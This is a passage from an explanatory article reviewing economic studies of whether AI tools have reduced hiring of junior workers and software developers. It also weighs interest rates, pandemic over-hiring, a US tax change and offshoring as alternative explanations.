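Companies may need fewer juniors if AI helps each of them finish more work, or if it does the simplest tasks without them. This could reduce junior hiring even though some experiments suggest that less experienced workers gain most from AI. Juniors could make up for this by taking over some of the seniors' work, but Hosseini and Lichtinger found little sign of this in job advertisements. When companies that adopted AI advertised for juniors, they listed fewer tasks that AI can do, while tasks typical of senior jobs did not become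 measurably more common.

The decline in junior hiring began only months after ChatGPT's release, when few companies could have automated much work. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that employers cut hiring because they expected AI to do the work soon. If those expectations were too high, junior hiring may recover. Until then, companies will train fewer future senior engineers, and the juniors they do hire may learn less if they leave their coding to AI.

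A company that advertises for AI specialists may be changing in other ways too, and employees can use AI without their company advertising for specialists. Chen and Stratton dated adoption from companies' own records and found no significant change in employment, but they could not rule out a substantial loss of engineering jobs.

Evidence from Scandinavia is also mixed. ProMarket reports that Swedish employers with many jobs exposed to AI hired fewer people aged 22 to 25, while layoffs and resignations changed only about a quarter as much. Swedish employment rules generally protect those who have been at a company longest, which gives employers another reason to avoid dismissing established staff.

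Humlum and Vestergaard's *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* found no significant effect on earnings or hours in any of 11 Danish occupations exposed to AI, including software development, and ruled out average effects larger than 1%, according to FlowingData (2025). The economists surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2023 and 2024, linked the answers to official records of pay and hours, and estimated the effects using difference-in-differences.

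A later version, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026), ruled out effects larger than 2% two years after ChatGPT's release. The result was the same for intensive users and for early-career jobs. Workers had taken on new tasks, such as checking AI's output. Some people who adopted the tools had moved into better-paid occupations, but too few to affect average earnings.

The Danish records are more representative than ADP's, and they include actual earnings and hours. But the Danish study follows workers only to late 2024, two years after ChatGPT's release and before coding agents were common. The American gap has widened since then, and the US government survey also showed only a small gap by 2024. Part of the apparent disagreement between the countries may therefore come from comparing different years and different kinds of data. The Danish study is good evidence that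 chatbots did not quickly change pay or hours in exposed jobs, but it cannot show the later effects of coding agents.

### Other explanations for fewer software jobs

Soon after the Stanford study appeared, Google economists argued that interest rates explained the decline in young people's employment, according to Fortune (2026). Rates began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release. Higher rates raise the cost of borrowing for projects that pay off years later, including much new software. Technology companies had also hired heavily during the pandemic, when people spent more time and money online, and had reason to stop as customers returned to shops and offices.

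For programmers, Crane and Soto's study is the most useful for separating these explanations from AI. They reasoned that a slump in an industry should affect its coders and other staff about equally. Suppose demand falls and a software company with 40 coders cuts its workforce by 10%. An even cut would leave 36 coders. If only 33 remain, something specific to coding probably accounts for the other three losses.

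Researchers predicted coders' employment across the whole economy from the growth of other jobs in the same industries. Coding jobs had already been falling behind the prediction by about 1 percentage point a year. After ChatGPT's release, they fell behind by a further 3.2 points a year, with an interval from about 2.0 to 4.5. The same calculation showed no clear change for the occupations least exposed to AI.

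Over three years, the extra shortfall comes to about 500,000 coding jobs. Crane and Soto do not claim that AI eliminated that many, partly because people who would have become coders may have found other good jobs, some of which now involve programming. The estimate also depends on which occupations count as coding. When they made that group about a quarter larger or smaller, nearly all the estimates still pointed to a slowdown, but about half were no longer statistically significant.

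The timing is inconclusive. The gap between actual and predicted employment widened clearly only in mid-2024, which fits a gradual response to improving tools. But a formal test for sudden changes put the break in June 2022, before ChatGPT was released. GitHub put Copilot on general sale that month, but companies are unlikely to have reacted so quickly. Crane and Soto think the test probably failed to separate the end of the pandemic from a later effect of AI.

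Over-hiring explains much of the slowdown in software industry employment. Employment at software publishers grew by about 9% a year before the pandemic and 10% a year during it, then hardly at all after ChatGPT's release. Across the industries that employ the most coders, total employment is now close to its pre-pandemic trend. Over-hiring explains less well why employment of coders fell relative to other jobs in the same industries. It could explain this if companies had hired too many coders in particular, but the resulting fall would then wrongly appear as an effect of AI in Crane and Soto's estimates.

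The pandemic boom does not fully explain the wider trend among young workers either. Their employment in the most exposed occupations rose by 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed ones by mid-2020, then fell by about 30. The fall had erased the boom's gains by November 2022, and the remaining drop of about 17 points came afterwards.

Interest rates do not seem to explain that trend either. Brynjolfsson and colleagues' estimate hardly changed when they allowed for how strongly each occupation had responded to earlier rate changes, and the gap kept widening after rates had peaked. Their measure of interest-rate sensitivity mainly reflects industries that make physical goods, so it may miss some of the effect on office work. Hosseini and Lichtinger found no evidence that unexpected rate changes affected junior workers differently at companies that adopted AI than at other companies.

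The tax change is harder to separate from AI because it applied directly to the cost of developing software. Until 2022, American companies could immediately deduct research costs, which usually include developers' salaries, from their taxable income. From 2022, they had to spread the deduction over several years. A start-up that earned $1 million and spent all of it on developers would have had no taxable profit under the old rule. If it could deduct only a fifth of the cost in the first year, it would owe tax on $800,000 it had already spent.

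Crane and Soto cite two studies of the tax change. One found that it reduced research spending, while the other, which covered more companies over a longer period, found no reduction in companies' own research. They also looked at industries outside those that employ the most coders, because the tax change should have mattered less there. Even in these industries, annual growth in coding jobs relative to other jobs was about 3 percentage points lower after ChatGPT's release than before. The tax change is therefore unlikely to explain the whole slowdown, though it may have contributed.

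Brynjolfsson and colleagues found much the same result for young workers when they excluded either technology companies or computer occupations. Neither the tax change nor the technology slump can therefore explain the trend across all exposed occupations. But these tests provide little evidence about programmers, because they exclude them or many of their employers. AI could be the reason there are fewer young customer service workers even if the end of the hiring boom is the main reason there are fewer young developers.

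For programmers, offshoring (moving work to cheaper countries) is the explanation these studies are least able to rule out. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar gap in occupations that people can't do from home, such as bank teller, but those jobs are much harder to move abroad than programming. If a company replaced ten American coders with ten in India and kept its other American staff, Crane and Soto's method would show the same drop as if AI had taken over the work. To tell the two apart, researchers would need to follow the same companies' programming teams in both countries.
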